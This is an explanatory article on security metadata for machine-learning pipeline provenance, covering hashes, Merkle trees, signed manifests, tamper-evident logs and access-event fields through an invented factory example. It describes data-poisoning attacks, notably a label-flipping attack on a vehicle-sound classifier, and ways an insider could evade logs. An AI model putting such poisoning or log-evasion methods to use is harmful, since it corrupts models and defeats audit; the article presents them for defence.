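# Security metadata in data provenance: recording access, authentication and tamper evidence across a machine-learning pipeline

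## What security metadata is and why a pipeline needs it

Data provenance is the history of a piece of data: where it came from, which people and programs handled it, and what they did to it. Database researchers were the first to use the idea, to explain how a query produced its answer. *Data provenance in security and privacy*, by Pan, Stakhanova and Ray, traces its spread to supply chains, scientific experiments and, more recently, computer security.

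A provenance record holds the history of one artifact. An artifact is anything a pipeline takes in or produces, such as a dataset, a script, a container (a packaged software environment), a model or a configuration file. Security metadata is the part of the record that covers who was allowed to act, how they proved who they were, and whether anything has changed since.

A machine-learning pipeline is the series of steps that turns raw data into a trained model and uses the model to make predictions. The model learns its rules from examples, whereas programmers write the rules of ordinary software in code that a reviewer can read. Anyone who can alter the examples can therefore alter the model's rules without changing any code, and a few thousand false labels in a million look much like the rest.

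### An invented factory

In this hypothetical example, a factory uses a model to monitor the motors on a production line and raise an alarm when one is developing a fault. The factory trains the model on 1,000,000 temperature and vibration readings from 40 sensors, an average of 25,000 per sensor. Three technicians label the readings as normal or faulty, and the factory retrains the model every month.

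| Stage | What comes out | Who can touch it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Raw readings | The 40 sensors, the gateway computer that relays their readings, the maintenance crew |
| Labelling | Labels | The three technicians |
| Preparation | Training set and test set | A data engineer and her cleaning script |
| Training | Model | The monthly training job, and the machine-learning engineer who configures it |
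| Evaluation | Test report | The same engineer, and a quality manager who approves the result |
| Deployment | Model running on the line | An operations engineer |
| Prediction | Alarm or no alarm | The live sensors, the gateway, the prediction service |

One more person belongs in every row: the administrator of the storage server, who can overwrite any file on it.

### The provenance graph

The usual way to draw provenance is as a directed graph, a set of points with arrows between them. Here is the factory's, with artifacts in square brackets and steps in round ones:

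```
[raw readings]            -> (labelling)   -> [labels]
[raw readings] + [labels] -> (preparation) -> [training set] + [test set]
[training set] + [script] -> (training)    -> [model]
[model] + [test set]      -> (evaluation)  -> [test report]
[model] + [test report]   -> (deployment)  -> [deployed model]
[deployed model] + [new reading] -> (prediction) -> [alarm or no alarm]
```

The most widely adopted vocabulary for such graphs is PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard. It has three kinds of point: entities (the artifacts), activities (the steps) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible). Named relations join them. For example, training "used" the training set, the model "was generated by" training, and training "was associated with" the engineer. These relations run from a result back to its origins. Other papers, including *A roadmap for privacy-enhanced secure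 data provenance* (Bertino, Ghinita and colleagues, 2014), draw the arrows in the direction the data travels, as in the drawing above. *A roadmap* also includes forwarders in the graph, which pass data on without changing it. The factory's gateway is a forwarder. The drawing omits it for brevity, but a real record should include it, because a forwarder is an easy place to insert a false reading.

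The graph is also acyclic, so no artifact can be its own ancestor. Monthly retraining doesn't create a loop, because June's model and July's are separate artifacts with separate nodes in the graph. Systems that record provenance inside an operating system number the versions of a file to avoid cycles, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on the State-of-the-art Data Provenance Approaches for Security Enforcement* (Alam and Wang, 2021).

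An investigator can trace the graph back from a missed fault to every reading, label and script that could have contributed to it, or forward from sensor 17 to every model trained on its readings. Both searches are reliable only if the entries along the path are accurate, and the graph alone doesn't stop anyone from writing a false one.

### Permission, identity and integrity

Most of what people put in a provenance record is descriptive metadata: source, date, units, licence. These entries are claims. Anyone who can edit the file can type "sensor 17" into the source field. Security metadata gives a reader some way of checking such claims, and it comes in three kinds. The factory's record for one month's labels might look like this:

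| Entry | Kind |
|---|---|
| Readings from sensors 1–40, labelled 3 June, internal use only | Descriptive |
| Technician 2 holds the labeller role; the server allowed her to write this file at 14:02 | Permission |
| Technician 2 logged in with a hardware key and signed the file | Identity |
| The digest of the file as she saved it | Integrity |

The literature has no agreed list of what security metadata should include. Bertino and colleagues build secure provenance on access control, privacy, integrity and accountability. Their access control corresponds to permission and includes who may read the record, while accountability depends on identity. Privacy is a separate problem because it means hiding the identities of those who appear in the record, even from readers with permission to see it. Pan and colleagues found that researchers disagree about which security properties provenance needs,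 though every study they reviewed treated integrity as central. They also found that the vast majority of provenance models have no security provisions. Prov-IoT, a model for networked devices, does include a place for "security metadata", but gives little detail about what should go there.

Three tools produce most of these entries.

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any size and computes a short string of fixed length, called the digest. The same file always gives the same digest. Changing even one of the million readings in the training set changes its digest, and if the hash function is sound, nobody has a practical way to build a second file that matches a recorded digest. The factory can therefore record the digest of its training set in the morning, compute it again just before training, and stop if the two differ. (A Merkle root does this for a whole list of items, and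 a tamper-evident log does it for a sequence of events.) The comparison doesn't show who made the change, and it fails if the intruder can replace the stored digest along with the file.

A digital signature links a file to its source. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signer's software computes the signature from the private key and the file's digest, and anyone can check it with the public key. If the check succeeds, the holder of that private key signed this exact content. Pan and colleagues write that hashing protects against tampering but gives no assurance about the source, which signatures provide. They distinguish authenticity, meaning a verified source, from non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that the source cannot later deny its part. Both are lost if the private key is stolen, because the thief can produce signatures that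 pass the same check.

Access control consists of rules about which identities may do what to which artifacts, and the software that enforces them. The classic design is the reference monitor, a checkpoint between users and data. Alam and Wang list its three requirements: nobody can tamper with it, every access goes through it, and it is small enough to verify. Each check can produce an access event, a log entry with the identity, action, artifact and outcome.

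### Poisoned data and forged inputs

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of training data to change what a model learns. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, says it can degrade or bias a model generally, or make it behave badly only in response to a specific feature of the data. In the factory, relabelling faults at random makes the detector worse overall, while relabelling only the faults of motor 9 may produce a detector that works everywhere except on motor 9. The agency reports that attackers are already poisoning training data, but it names no affected organisations, so it is hard to judge how common this is.

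A forged input is data presented as coming from a source that did not produce it. It can enter during training, where it is one way to poison the model, or later, when the model is making predictions. Poisoning can also happen without forgery, as when a dishonest technician mislabels readings under her own name.

Alam and Wang give an example from a smart home. When Alice comes in, a motion detector switches the house to "home mode", which turns on a light, and the light causes a window to open and a coffee machine to start. Bob, who is outside, uses his own equipment to fake a motion event, and the window opens. An analyst can use the provenance graph to trace the open window back to the motion event that caused it.

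The example leaves open how Bob does it, which matters a good deal for security metadata. If his equipment sends a message in the detector's name, a signature check would reject the forged input. If he fools the detector into sensing motion, the detector would produce the event itself and sign it as usual.

### What a check can establish

Preventing a change, detecting it and attributing it are separate tasks. Suppose 2,000 of the factory's labels flip from "faulty" to "normal" overnight. Access control could have prevented this by refusing the write. Comparing digests the next morning detects the change. Signatures and access events help attribute it to a key or an account, but they don't establish whether the owner was using it.

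If technician 2 enters the same 2,000 false labels during her shift, access control does not stop her, because she has permission. The digest also matches, because the factory computes it after she saves. Only attribution still helps, by tracing the labels to her, and only once someone has another reason to doubt them. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that prevention is often more effective than detection for data risks, which seems right for the overnight intruder. Preventing the technician's false labels would require something other than a permission check, such as a second person labelling the same readings.

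Data is authentic if it came from its stated source and has not changed since, and true if it matches the world. If sensor 17 works loose and reads four degrees high, its signed readings are authentic but false. A figure that a technician copies correctly from a gauge onto an unsigned sheet is true, but nobody can authenticate it. Hashes and signatures address only authenticity. The Australian agency cautions that they verify data against its source and do not detect modifications made before publication. Pan and colleagues add that most provenance methods assume the physical devices are trustworthy.

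The US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners similarly warn in *AI Data Security* (2025) that signed media metadata alone "does not allow a consumer to determine whether a piece of content is ...", quoting an earlier joint paper on such metadata.

### The joint guidance of May 2025

The NSA wrote that document with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They address it mainly to organisations that use AI in daily operations, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It covers three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, which is the gradual departure of live data from the data the model learned from. Its life-cycle table takes six stages from the US National Institute of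 Standards and Technology and attaches security concerns to each. In shortened form:

| Stage | Focus for data security | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Security measures and threat modelling from the start | Supply chain |
| Collect and process data | Integrity, authenticity, encryption, access controls, secure transfer | Supply chain, malicious modification |
| Build and use model | Protecting data from tampering, securing the training environment | Supply chain, malicious modification |
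| Verify and validate | Security testing, validating data integrity | Supply chain, malicious modification |
| Deploy and use | Strict access controls, secure interfaces, watching for anomalies | All three |
| Operate and monitor | Continuing risk assessment, audits, incident response | All three |

The agencies want verification and validation repeated whenever new data or user feedback enters the model, with that data held to the same security standards as the original training data. The factory would therefore repeat these checks every month.

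Ten recommended practices follow the table, and four of them directly concern security metadata. The first is to track provenance in a cryptographically signed database with an append-only ledger of changes, so that no single party can manipulate the data undetected. In the factory, this practice is aimed at the storage administrator. The second is to use checksums and cryptographic hashes to verify data in storage and in transit. The third is to sign the original data and have each person who revises it sign their revision. The agencies recommend using signature standards that should withstand quantum computers, and trusted certificate authorities to support the verification. The fourth is to classify data by sensitivity and set access controls to match.

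The supply-chain section recommends that an organisation sign a dataset on receiving it. If someone permanently alters an item, for instance by cropping an image, the organisation should add the altered version as a new entry and document the change. Before a training run, it should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, it should abort the run and audit the whole database.

The agencies write that hashes safeguard authenticity, but according to Pan and colleagues, authenticity requires a signature. They also call the ledger "immutable" and then concede that an organisation may need to delete old material, without explaining how to do that and keep the history checkable. The bigger gap for anyone building a pipeline is that the agencies recommend practices but do not specify which fields a provenance entry or an access event should contain.

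The guidance does not appear to have a newer edition. NSA's list of publications, *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance*, still dates it 22 May 2025. The list labels revised documents as updates, and its NSA entries for January to mid-July 2026 and for 22 July to 23 November 2026 include no revision of this one. NCSC-NZ's page for the guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) data security* (2025), shows only the original date of 23 May 2025.

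The Australian supply-chain guidance quoted above, a separate document, did change. Its March 2026 edition names agencies from eight countries, and the change log, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists a new section on quarantining and testing data before internal use. The guidance refers readers to separate advice for general data security. It is more cautious about provenance than the May 2025 text, describing methods that would show every change to a dataset since its creation as still "in development".

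## How hashes and append-only logs expose changes

The factory can detect an overnight change to its training set by comparing two digests, but a mismatch shows only that the file is different, not whether one label or all million rows changed. Finding what changed requires an older copy of the file or more digests. Protecting the stored digest from an intruder who would replace it requires a log that even its operator cannot rewrite without being detected.

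### From one digest to a tree

SHA-256, the hash function in most of the designs below, produces 32-byte digests. Cutting the training file into chunks and recording a digest for each is a simple improvement on a single digest for the whole file. With 1,000 chunks of 1,000 rows, the digests take up 32,000 bytes, and after a single flipped label the data engineer has 1,000 rows to search. If every chunk has the same number of bytes, one extra character near the top of the file shifts everything after it, and the later digests change even though the rows don't. Cutting between rows avoids this, but the engineer then has to record where each chunk starts and how long it is.

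The extreme case is one digest per row. This shows which row changed, but the list of digests is now 32 megabytes long and needs protection of its own. A Merkle tree removes the need to protect the whole list. The factory hashes each row to get a leaf, hashes the leaves in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one digest remains. It only has to sign and protect this last digest, called the Merkle root.

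What goes into a leaf decides what the root protects. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, uses this formula for a collection of vehicle sounds from road junctions in Melbourne:

```
leaf = SHA-256( id || label || digest of sound file || digest of features )
```

The double bars mean the fields are joined end to end. The features the model learns from are a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time. The training program recomputes the root before it loads any data and stops if the result differs from the signed root.

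Dahme's own attack is a good argument for including the label. He trained a small neural network to recognise six kinds of vehicle from about 9,600 clips, then relabelled 48 truck clips as cars. Over three training runs, the poisoned model classified an average of 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% because trucks make up only 2.7% of the clips. The attack didn't change the sound files or spectrograms, so a tree built from those alone would have had the same root for the clean and the poisoned data. The factory could easily leave out the labels, because they come from technicians while the readings come from sensors, and the two are probably stored in separate files. Changes to anything else outside the leaves, such as the list that assigns rows to the training set or the test set, would also leave the root unchanged.

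(The attack was easier than 48 clips in 9,600 makes it sound. The training data held only about 182 truck clips, so Dahme relabelled a quarter of them. There is also a loose end in his figures: at the highest setting he reports 192 relabelled truck clips, which is more than 182.)

Dahme's formula has no separators or field widths, so taken literally, it can produce the same leaf for two different rows. Suppose the factory numbers its rows and uses label 0 for normal and label 10 for a bearing fault. Row 52 with label 10 and row 521 with label 0 both begin with the characters 5210. If the digests that follow are also the same, the leaves are identical, and an intruder can turn a fault into a normal reading by moving one digit from the label to the identifier. The factory can prevent this by fixing the widths of the identifier and label or writing each field's length in front of it. The digests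 don't need this because their length never varies.

Hashes can also produce false alarms. If one program writes a temperature as 61.4 and another writes it as 61.40, the digests differ even though the data is the same. The pipeline therefore needs one agreed format for each value before hashing.

### A worked example

The hash tree below covers eight rows. The label in row 6 has changed from "faulty" to "normal", and asterisks mark the digests this affects.

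```
                        root*
                /                  \
            n1-4                    n5-8*
          /      \                /       \
       n1-2      n3-4         n5-6*       n7-8
       /  \      /  \         /  \        /  \
     d1    d2  d3    d4     d5    d6*   d7    d8
```

Four of the fifteen digests change: the leaf d6, the two digests above it, and the root. If the factory has kept all the old digests, it can start at the root and follow the differences down to row 6 without looking at any other row. If it has kept only the old root, it can tell only that something changed.

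The tree can also show that a single row belongs to the dataset. Suppose the maker of sensor 17 wants to check that row 6 really was in the June training set, and has the signed root but not the other rows. The factory sends row 6 with three digests: d5, n7-8 and n1-4. The sensor maker then takes these steps:

1. Hash row 6 to get d6.
2. Hash d5 and d6 together to get n5-6.
3. Hash n5-6 and n7-8 together to get n5-8.
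4. Hash n1-4 and n5-8 together and compare the result with the signed root.

This is an inclusion proof, and the three digests are the siblings of the digests on the path from the row to the root. It works because nobody can practically find a different row 6, or different siblings, that would lead to the same root. It can't prove that a row is absent. For that, the factory would have to sort the rows by identifier and show that the rows on either side of the missing identifier are adjacent.

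Each doubling of the dataset adds one digest to the proof. For a tree over 1,000,000 rows, a proof needs at most 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Some proofs are shorter because a million isn't a power of two. Under the most common rule for building the tree, the last 64 rows need only 12 digests. Keeping every digest in the tree takes about 64 megabytes, which is a small amount of storage if it saves the data engineer from searching a million rows by hand.

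Two details of how the tree is built can make its root unreliable as evidence of changes. First, someone could join the digests d1 and d2 in the tree above and present the result as a row. Four such "rows" would give the same root as the real eight. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of website certificates, prevents this by adding a byte of value 0 before every leaf and a byte of value 1 before every pair before hashing. Second, designs treat leftover rows differently when the number of rows is odd, and some add padding. Two honest parties with different rules will get different roots from the same data, so the factory should record the rule, the hash function and any chunk size next to the root.

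### VAMP, a design for the whole pipeline

A tree over rows protects a dataset, but a pipeline also contains scripts, containers and models. In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, Stokes, England and Kane (2021) of Microsoft Research describe VAMP, an early system that covers all of them. They based VAMP on a system that news organisations including the BBC and the New York Times had adopted to authenticate images and video. They write that two earlier provenance systems for machine learning did not use cryptographic hashes.

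VAMP gives every artifact a manifest, a signed file that ties a description to the artifact through its digests. These are the main fields, with what the factory might enter for its June training set:

| Field | Meaning | Factory entry |
|---|---|---|
| ObjectID | The publisher's identifier | June training set |
| MasterCopyLocator | Address of a stable copy | Path on the storage server |
| EncodingInformation | File type or compression | Gzip |
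| OriginManifestID | Manifests of the artifacts it came from | June readings, June labels |
| Copyright | Copyright notice | The factory |
| ObjectHash | Digest of the whole artifact | One SHA-256 digest |
| ChunkDigest | Digests of its chunks, in order | One digest per chunk |

The manifest contains two of the three kinds of security metadata, with integrity in its digests and identity in its signature. None of these fields records who had permission to change the training set or who tried to change it.

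Stokes and colleagues call the link between manifest and artifact a content binding. A static binding is one digest over the whole artifact, which suits a script or a small dataset. A fixed-length chunk binding cuts a large file into equal pieces. A box-based binding follows the internal structure of media files such as MP4. The published version of their paper adds an offset-length binding, which records where each piece starts and how long it is. They need it for minibatches, the small groups of examples a model learns from one at a time, because rows of text vary in length. An engineer often tries several minibatch sizes, and VAMP must compute the digests again for each size. Leaves for individual rows would avoid this, since a row's digest doesn't depend on how the engineer groups the rows.

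In VAMP, the dataset's creator makes and signs a manifest. Whoever trains the model checks the signatures and digests of the data and software before training, then signs a manifest for the model. The user checks that manifest before making predictions. A "transformation manifest" links to the manifests of an artifact's sources, so a reader can trace the signed records from a fine-tuned model (one given further training for a new purpose) to the original model and its data. VAMP also writes each manifest, or its digest, to a shared ledger and receives a receipt, which a user can check without consulting the ledger.

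VAMP's weak point is its security assumptions. In the 2021 version, Stokes and colleagues assume that the operating system of every computer involved is secure, along with the VAMP service, the manifest database, the software tools, the ledger and the certificate authorities. They call this reasonable because VAMP's developers build and manage it with security as the primary consideration. That reason describes the developers' intent, and the assumption excludes some of the most likely attackers. If the factory's storage administrator also runs the machine that checks the manifests, she can alter the training set and switch off the check. The published version omits the threat model.

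Neither version reports a trial of VAMP against a poisoning attack, and the title overstates what the design does. The conclusion of the 2021 version more carefully claims only to mitigate "one class" of such attacks. VAMP would detect changes made to the factory's labels after the manifest exists, but if technician 2 enters false labels beforehand, it would protect those labels from later changes too.

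### Protecting the log

The factory now has a stream of roots, manifests and access events to protect. The storage administrator can overwrite these small records as easily as the data, so the log that holds them needs to make any rewriting visible.

The oldest approach is a hash chain. Each entry's digest covers the entry itself and the digest before it:

```
digest of entry 500 = H( entry 500 || digest of entry 499 )
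```

Changing entry 200 changes its digest and every digest after it. But computing the digests requires no secret, so an administrator who holds the whole log can change entry 200, quickly recompute the digests from that point on, and produce a chain that looks valid. She can also delete the last 20 entries and leave a shorter chain that looks valid. Someone else can detect either change only if they already hold an original digest from the affected part of the log.

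An auditor who does hold one must still go through every entry between one digest and the next to check the chain. To reduce this work, Crosby and Wallach built a log on a Merkle tree in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. They write that a hash chain might need an 800-megabyte trace to prove that a randomly chosen event belongs to a log of 80 million, whereas their prototype returned a 3-kilobyte proof. The prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware computed the signatures. At the slower rate, logging an event for each of the factory's million readings would take under ten minutes.

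Such a log has entries instead of rows. Each time the log grows, the operator signs and publishes the new root, called the head. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log under a given head. The log also needs a consistency proof, which shows that the log under a newer head still contains every entry it had under an older one, unchanged and in the same order.

Laurie and colleagues give an example with seven entries. Suppose the quality manager kept the head from when the log had four entries. That head is the digest of entries 1 to 4, which forms the left half of the new tree. The operator sends her one digest, covering entries 5 to 7. She hashes it together with her old head and compares the result with the new head. If the operator had altered entry 2 in the meantime, the digest of the new tree's left half would differ from the head she kept, and no digest he could find would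 make her result match the new head. When the old head isn't the left half of the new tree, the proof needs more digests. It would need four if she had kept the head for three entries. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 digests, or 672 bytes.

### Certificate Transparency as a model

The best-known logs of this kind are those of Certificate Transparency, which Laurie and colleagues specify. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate to confirm that the website is the bank's. Certification authorities issue these certificates, and an authority that makes a mistake or is controlled by an intruder can issue a certificate for the bank's name to somebody else. In Certificate Transparency, authorities submit certificates to public logs, which the bank can watch for any it didn't request. The bank can then find out about a bad certificate, although the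 logs don't prevent an authority from issuing one.

When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp that works as a receipt. If the holder later asks for an inclusion proof and the operator can't supply one, the receipt is evidence against the operator. Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data, although they specify it only for certificates. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* describes Trillian, ready-made software that keeps a Merkle-tree log of arbitrary records. The factory could record the manifest of each month's training set in such a log and let its customers or its insurer check it.

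What gets caught depends on who holds which heads:

| Arrangement | Edited entry | Backdated entry | Missing final entries | Two versions of the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain, everything with the operator | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| One auditor keeps old heads and demands consistency proofs | Exposed, if a kept head covers it | Exposed to that auditor | Exposed, back to the latest kept head | Hidden |
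| An outside service timestamps each head | Exposed to anyone with the stamped head | Exposed to anyone, to within the gap between stamps | Exposed, if someone else kept a later stamped head | Hidden |
| Several auditors compare the heads they hold | Exposed, if any kept head covers it | Exposed to those auditors | Exposed, back to the latest head any of them kept | Exposed |

A digest contains no reliable time, so a record can be backdated. Suppose the data engineer should have approved a batch of labels on 2 June but approves it on 10 June, after setting her computer's clock back to 2 June. Her signature is valid but carries the wrong date. Stokes and colleagues give this weakness in plain signatures as one reason for using a ledger, which fixes the order of publication. If the approval is entry 900 in the factory's log and the head of 3 June covered only 500 entries, the 2 June date is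 false.

The quality manager can see this if she kept the head of 3 June, but an outsider must trust her about when she received it. With an external timestamp, an independent service signs the head together with the current time, which shows that the head and everything under it existed by then. If the service stamps the head every hour, the engineer can backdate an entry by less than an hour. A file stamped in June may still have existed since March, because the timestamp shows only the latest date by which it was created.

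Dated heads also help against what Dahme calls "harvest-now, forge-later" attacks, in which someone collects signed manifests today and forges new ones once a quantum computer can break the signatures. He proposes newer signatures that should resist this. A forged manifest would also be missing from any log whose head was published and widely copied years earlier, and he notes that SHA-256 should resist quantum computers well enough for this purpose.

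### One log for the auditor, another for everyone else

An operator can defeat both kinds of proof by keeping two logs. Suppose the storage administrator shows the quality manager a log that includes the overnight change to 2,000 labels, and shows the insurer a log that doesn't. Each log is consistent with its own earlier versions, so every inclusion proof and consistency proof succeeds. A timestamping service will also stamp both heads, since it receives only digests.

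Laurie and colleagues admit that an operator can get around their auditing in this way. Although their system is meant to avoid having to trust people, they write that this weakness requires users to treat each log as a trusted third party. They leave the remedies outside their specification.

Crosby and Wallach include a remedy in their design. Whoever adds an entry must pass the signed head on to auditors immediately, and the auditors must exchange what they receive, or the operator must publish each head somewhere that everyone sees. If the quality manager and the insurer hold different heads for a log of the same length, the administrator's signatures on both are evidence that she showed them different logs. If the lengths differ, they can ask for a consistency proof, which she can't produce if the logs conflict. The design still requires at least one honest auditor, and some auditor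 must check every head. In a small factory, that probably means sending heads to someone outside the company, because two managers who both read them from the administrator's server aren't really independent auditors.

Without the exchange, entries can also disappear before anyone has a later head. Crosby and Wallach argue that if an operator knows nobody will check a new entry, the log isn't tamper-evident for that entry. They contrast this with forward integrity, an older approach that protects only the entries made before an intruder takes over and assumes the operator is honest until then. Forward integrity would suit the factory if it trusted its administrator but worried about intruders.

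None of these arrangements reveals an event that nobody logged. If the administrator copies the training set onto a USB drive in a way that bypasses the logging software, the log has no entry for that event. Every proof still succeeds, because each one compares the log with itself or with another copy of it. The proofs also can't detect entries that were false when they were logged. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious participant can insert garbage, which the log will then preserve.

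Certificate Transparency offers a partial solution, in which browsers are meant to refuse any certificate that isn't in a log, so an authority gains nothing by leaving one out. The factory can similarly have its training job refuse any dataset whose manifest isn't in the log, so that an unlogged change to the training set stops the job. This works for changes because the training job must later accept the changed file. It doesn't help with the USB drive, because reading a file requires no later acceptance.

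### The cost of hashing very large artifacts

Hashing the factory's data takes very little time. A million rows of 100 bytes each come to 100 megabytes, which an ordinary computer can hash in about a second or less. Large models take longer to hash, and two papers from 2025 propose moving the work from the central processor (CPU) to the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model.

Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, hashed GPT2-XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model that is small by current standards, on a CPU. This took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. An engineer who has to wait that long at every load will be tempted to check only once. Gan and Ghodsi's system, which builds on the signing service Sigstore, splits the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes them in parallel on thousands of GPU threads, and combines the results in a Merkle tree.

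The headline speedup of 269 times is for GPT2-XL with SHA-3, a newer hash function. With SHA-256, the gain on the same GPU ranged from 1.1 to 30 times, because modern CPUs already compute SHA-256 quickly using special instructions. The A100, a data-centre GPU, reached 52 times with SHA-256 on GPT2-XL. Copying all of a model's layers into one block before hashing needs as much extra memory as the model itself, which is 8,623 megabytes for GPT2-XL, while hashing the layers in place needs 54 megabytes.

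Training data raises a problem that models don't: programs usually shuffle it, and a Merkle root depends on the order of the rows. Gan and Ghodsi switch to a lattice hash for datasets. It hashes each example separately and adds up the results, and since addition gives the same total in any order, the software can keep a running sum as shuffled batches arrive. It can keep a separate sum for each supplier and compare each one with that supplier's signed digest. Adding or removing an example takes one addition or subtraction. (A sum needs more care than an ordinary digest, since an attacker can look for a combination of false examples that happens to add up to the right total. Long digests make that search harder.)

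In tests with batches of 32, authentication took 41% of the preparation time for a set of small images on the CPU and 13% with Sentry. For a set of text questions, the share fell from 76% to 5%. Storing a digest and a source for every example added 6.5% to the size of the image set and 5% to the text set.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), who work at Intel, describe software for verifying models of 100 gigabytes or more in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. The software connects to Atlas, a framework for recording what happens to a model over its life. They claim to cut the time for checking a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, which is plausible but loosely supported. They also estimate that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each. That is roughly a minute per 100 gigabytes, so their starting figure of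 "minutes" looks too high. Elsewhere they promise less than a millisecond per gigabyte. By their own figures, moving data to the GPU at 32 gigabytes a second takes about 31 milliseconds per gigabyte, so they can achieve this only for data already on the GPU. Gan and Ghodsi's timings are the better guide, though the largest model they timed is much smaller.

Hashing a model on the GPU has a security benefit as well as a speed benefit. When the CPU checks a model and then sends it to the GPU, an intruder can change it in transit, after the check. Spoczynski and Melara want to prevent this by checking and running the model in the same place, inside hardware that can attest to the check. The attestation depends on Intel features that they list as still to come. Gan and Ghodsi assume that all tampering happens before the model reaches GPU memory.

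The factory has the same gap, but a longer one, if it checks the training set in the morning and trains at night. The simplest fix is for the training job to hash the rows as it reads them and discard the model if the final root does not match the expected root.

### Guessable digests and salts

An outsider can sometimes recover a short, predictable record from its digest by guessing, although people often treat digests as safe to publish because nobody can work backwards from a digest to the file. Suppose the outsider has the leaf digest for a reading from sensor 17 at 14:02, knows how the factory formats its rows, and wants the temperature and the label. If temperatures run from 20.0 to 120.0 degrees in steps of a tenth, there are 1,001 possible values and two possible labels. A laptop can hash all 2,002 combinations in a tiny fraction of a second, and the outsider can then see which one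 matches the digest.

Inclusion proofs routinely reveal such digests. In the eight-row example, the proof for row 6 contains d5, so the sensor maker who asked about row 6 can use it to guess at row 5. The factory may not mind if those guesses reveal temperatures, but it would mind if the rows held employees' medical results or the names of people who logged in.

The standard defence is a salt, a long random value that the factory adds to each row before hashing:

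```
leaf = H( salt || row )
```

With a salt of 16 random bytes, the outsider would have to guess the salt as well as the temperature, which is infeasible. The factory reveals a row's salt only to someone entitled to check that row. Each row needs its own salt, because if all the rows shared one, the sensor maker would learn it with the proof for row 6 and could then guess the temperature in row 5. The salt must also stay secret, unlike the salts in password files, which only have to differ from each other.

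Salts for a million rows take up 16 megabytes. The factory could save that space by computing every salt from one master key, but it would give up the useful ability to destroy a single row's salt. If it accidentally loses a stored salt, it can no longer prove what that row contained.

### Deleting from an append-only record

Data protection laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation can require an organisation to erase personal data. The factory's log contains such data, including technician 2's name, her login times and every file she signed. The log seems a poor place to keep data the factory may have to erase, because nobody can alter it without detection. The joint guidance of May 2025 gives no method for erasing entries from such a log.

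A Merkle tree allows the factory to delete an entry's text without breaking the log, because the tree needs only the entry's digest. The factory can delete the text of entry 200 and keep its leaf digest as a stub. Every digest above it stays the same, so the old heads remain valid and the proofs for all other entries still work. If the entry had its own salt, the factory destroys that too, so that nobody can recover the text by guessing. A more cautious design keeps personal details out of the log and logs only salted digests of records held elsewhere. Before building the log, the factory should ask lawyers whether the law still regards the leftover digest as personal data.

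An operator who is allowed to delete log entries might delete the wrong ones. Crosby and Wallach propose labelling entries in the tree with attributes, so that the operator and auditors can agree on a rule for deletion and the operator can later prove that it deleted only entries the rule allows. The factory might let login records expire after two years but keep label approvals permanently.

Erasure still makes poisoned data harder to investigate. Suppose technician 2 leaves, the factory erases her labels at her request, and the detector begins to miss faults on motor 9. The stubs prove that her rows were in the June training set, but investigators can no longer see the labels that the June model learned from.

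## Recording who acted and with what permission

Tamper evidence doesn't make an incomplete log entry useful. If the factory's log holds only the line "labels changed, 14:02", nobody can work out later who changed them, how the server verified their identity, or which rule allowed the change.

### What an access event should contain

The server that enforces the permissions should write the access events, because a person could skip or edit entries that their own software writes. Nine fields cover most of what an investigator needs. The right-hand column shows a complete entry for technician 2's labels of 3 June.

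| Field | Purpose | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The person or program that acted | Technician 2 |
| Authentication method | How the server confirmed the identity | Hardware key |
| Role | Which set of permissions she was using | Labeller |
| Action | What she tried to do | Replace the June label file |
| Artifact digest | The exact content involved | Before: 7c1e…; after: e4a9… |
| Decision | Whether the server allowed it | Allowed |
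| Policy version | The rules in force at that moment | Access policy 12 |
| Approver | The second person whose consent the rules require | Technician 3, who approved e4a9… at 13:55 |
| Time | When it happened, by the server's clock | 2026-06-03, 14:02:17 UTC |

Technician 3 approved a digest, so her approval covers one exact version of the file. If technician 2 had changed even one label after 13:55, the digests would have differed and the server would not have saved the file.

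Some of these fields show their value only when something goes wrong. If the factory learns in July that an intruder has been collecting passwords, it can use the authentication field to find every session that relied on a password alone. An investigator in September needs the policy version to judge the June change by the rules in force at the time, which may no longer be in the current policy file.

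The provenance chain, which Pan and colleagues describe as widely used for documents, records less. Each record holds the user, the changes, the document's digest and a signed checksum that depends on the previous record. This covers three of the nine fields: identity, action and digest. The chain records only changes that people made, so a refused change leaves no record.

### Refusals, permission changes and silences

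Refused attempts are often the earliest sign of an intruder. If someone tries 38 accounts without success and gets in with the 39th, a log of only successful actions shows one ordinary login. Logging refusals adds a lot of noise, mostly from mistyped passwords and badly configured scripts. It can also expose passwords, because people sometimes type them into the username box, so the server shouldn't store unknown usernames as typed.

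Changes to permissions matter because they can make an improper action look proper. Suppose the storage administrator does this one night:

| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| 01:50 | Gives her own account the labeller role and drops the rule that requires an approver |
| 02:00 | Replaces the label file |
| 02:10 | Removes the role and restores the rule |

A log that records only file access would contain one entry, an allowed change by an account with the labeller role. The change looks very different alongside the entries for 01:50 and 02:10. The log should also record password resets and newly registered hardware keys, because anyone who can add a key to technician 2's account can act as her.

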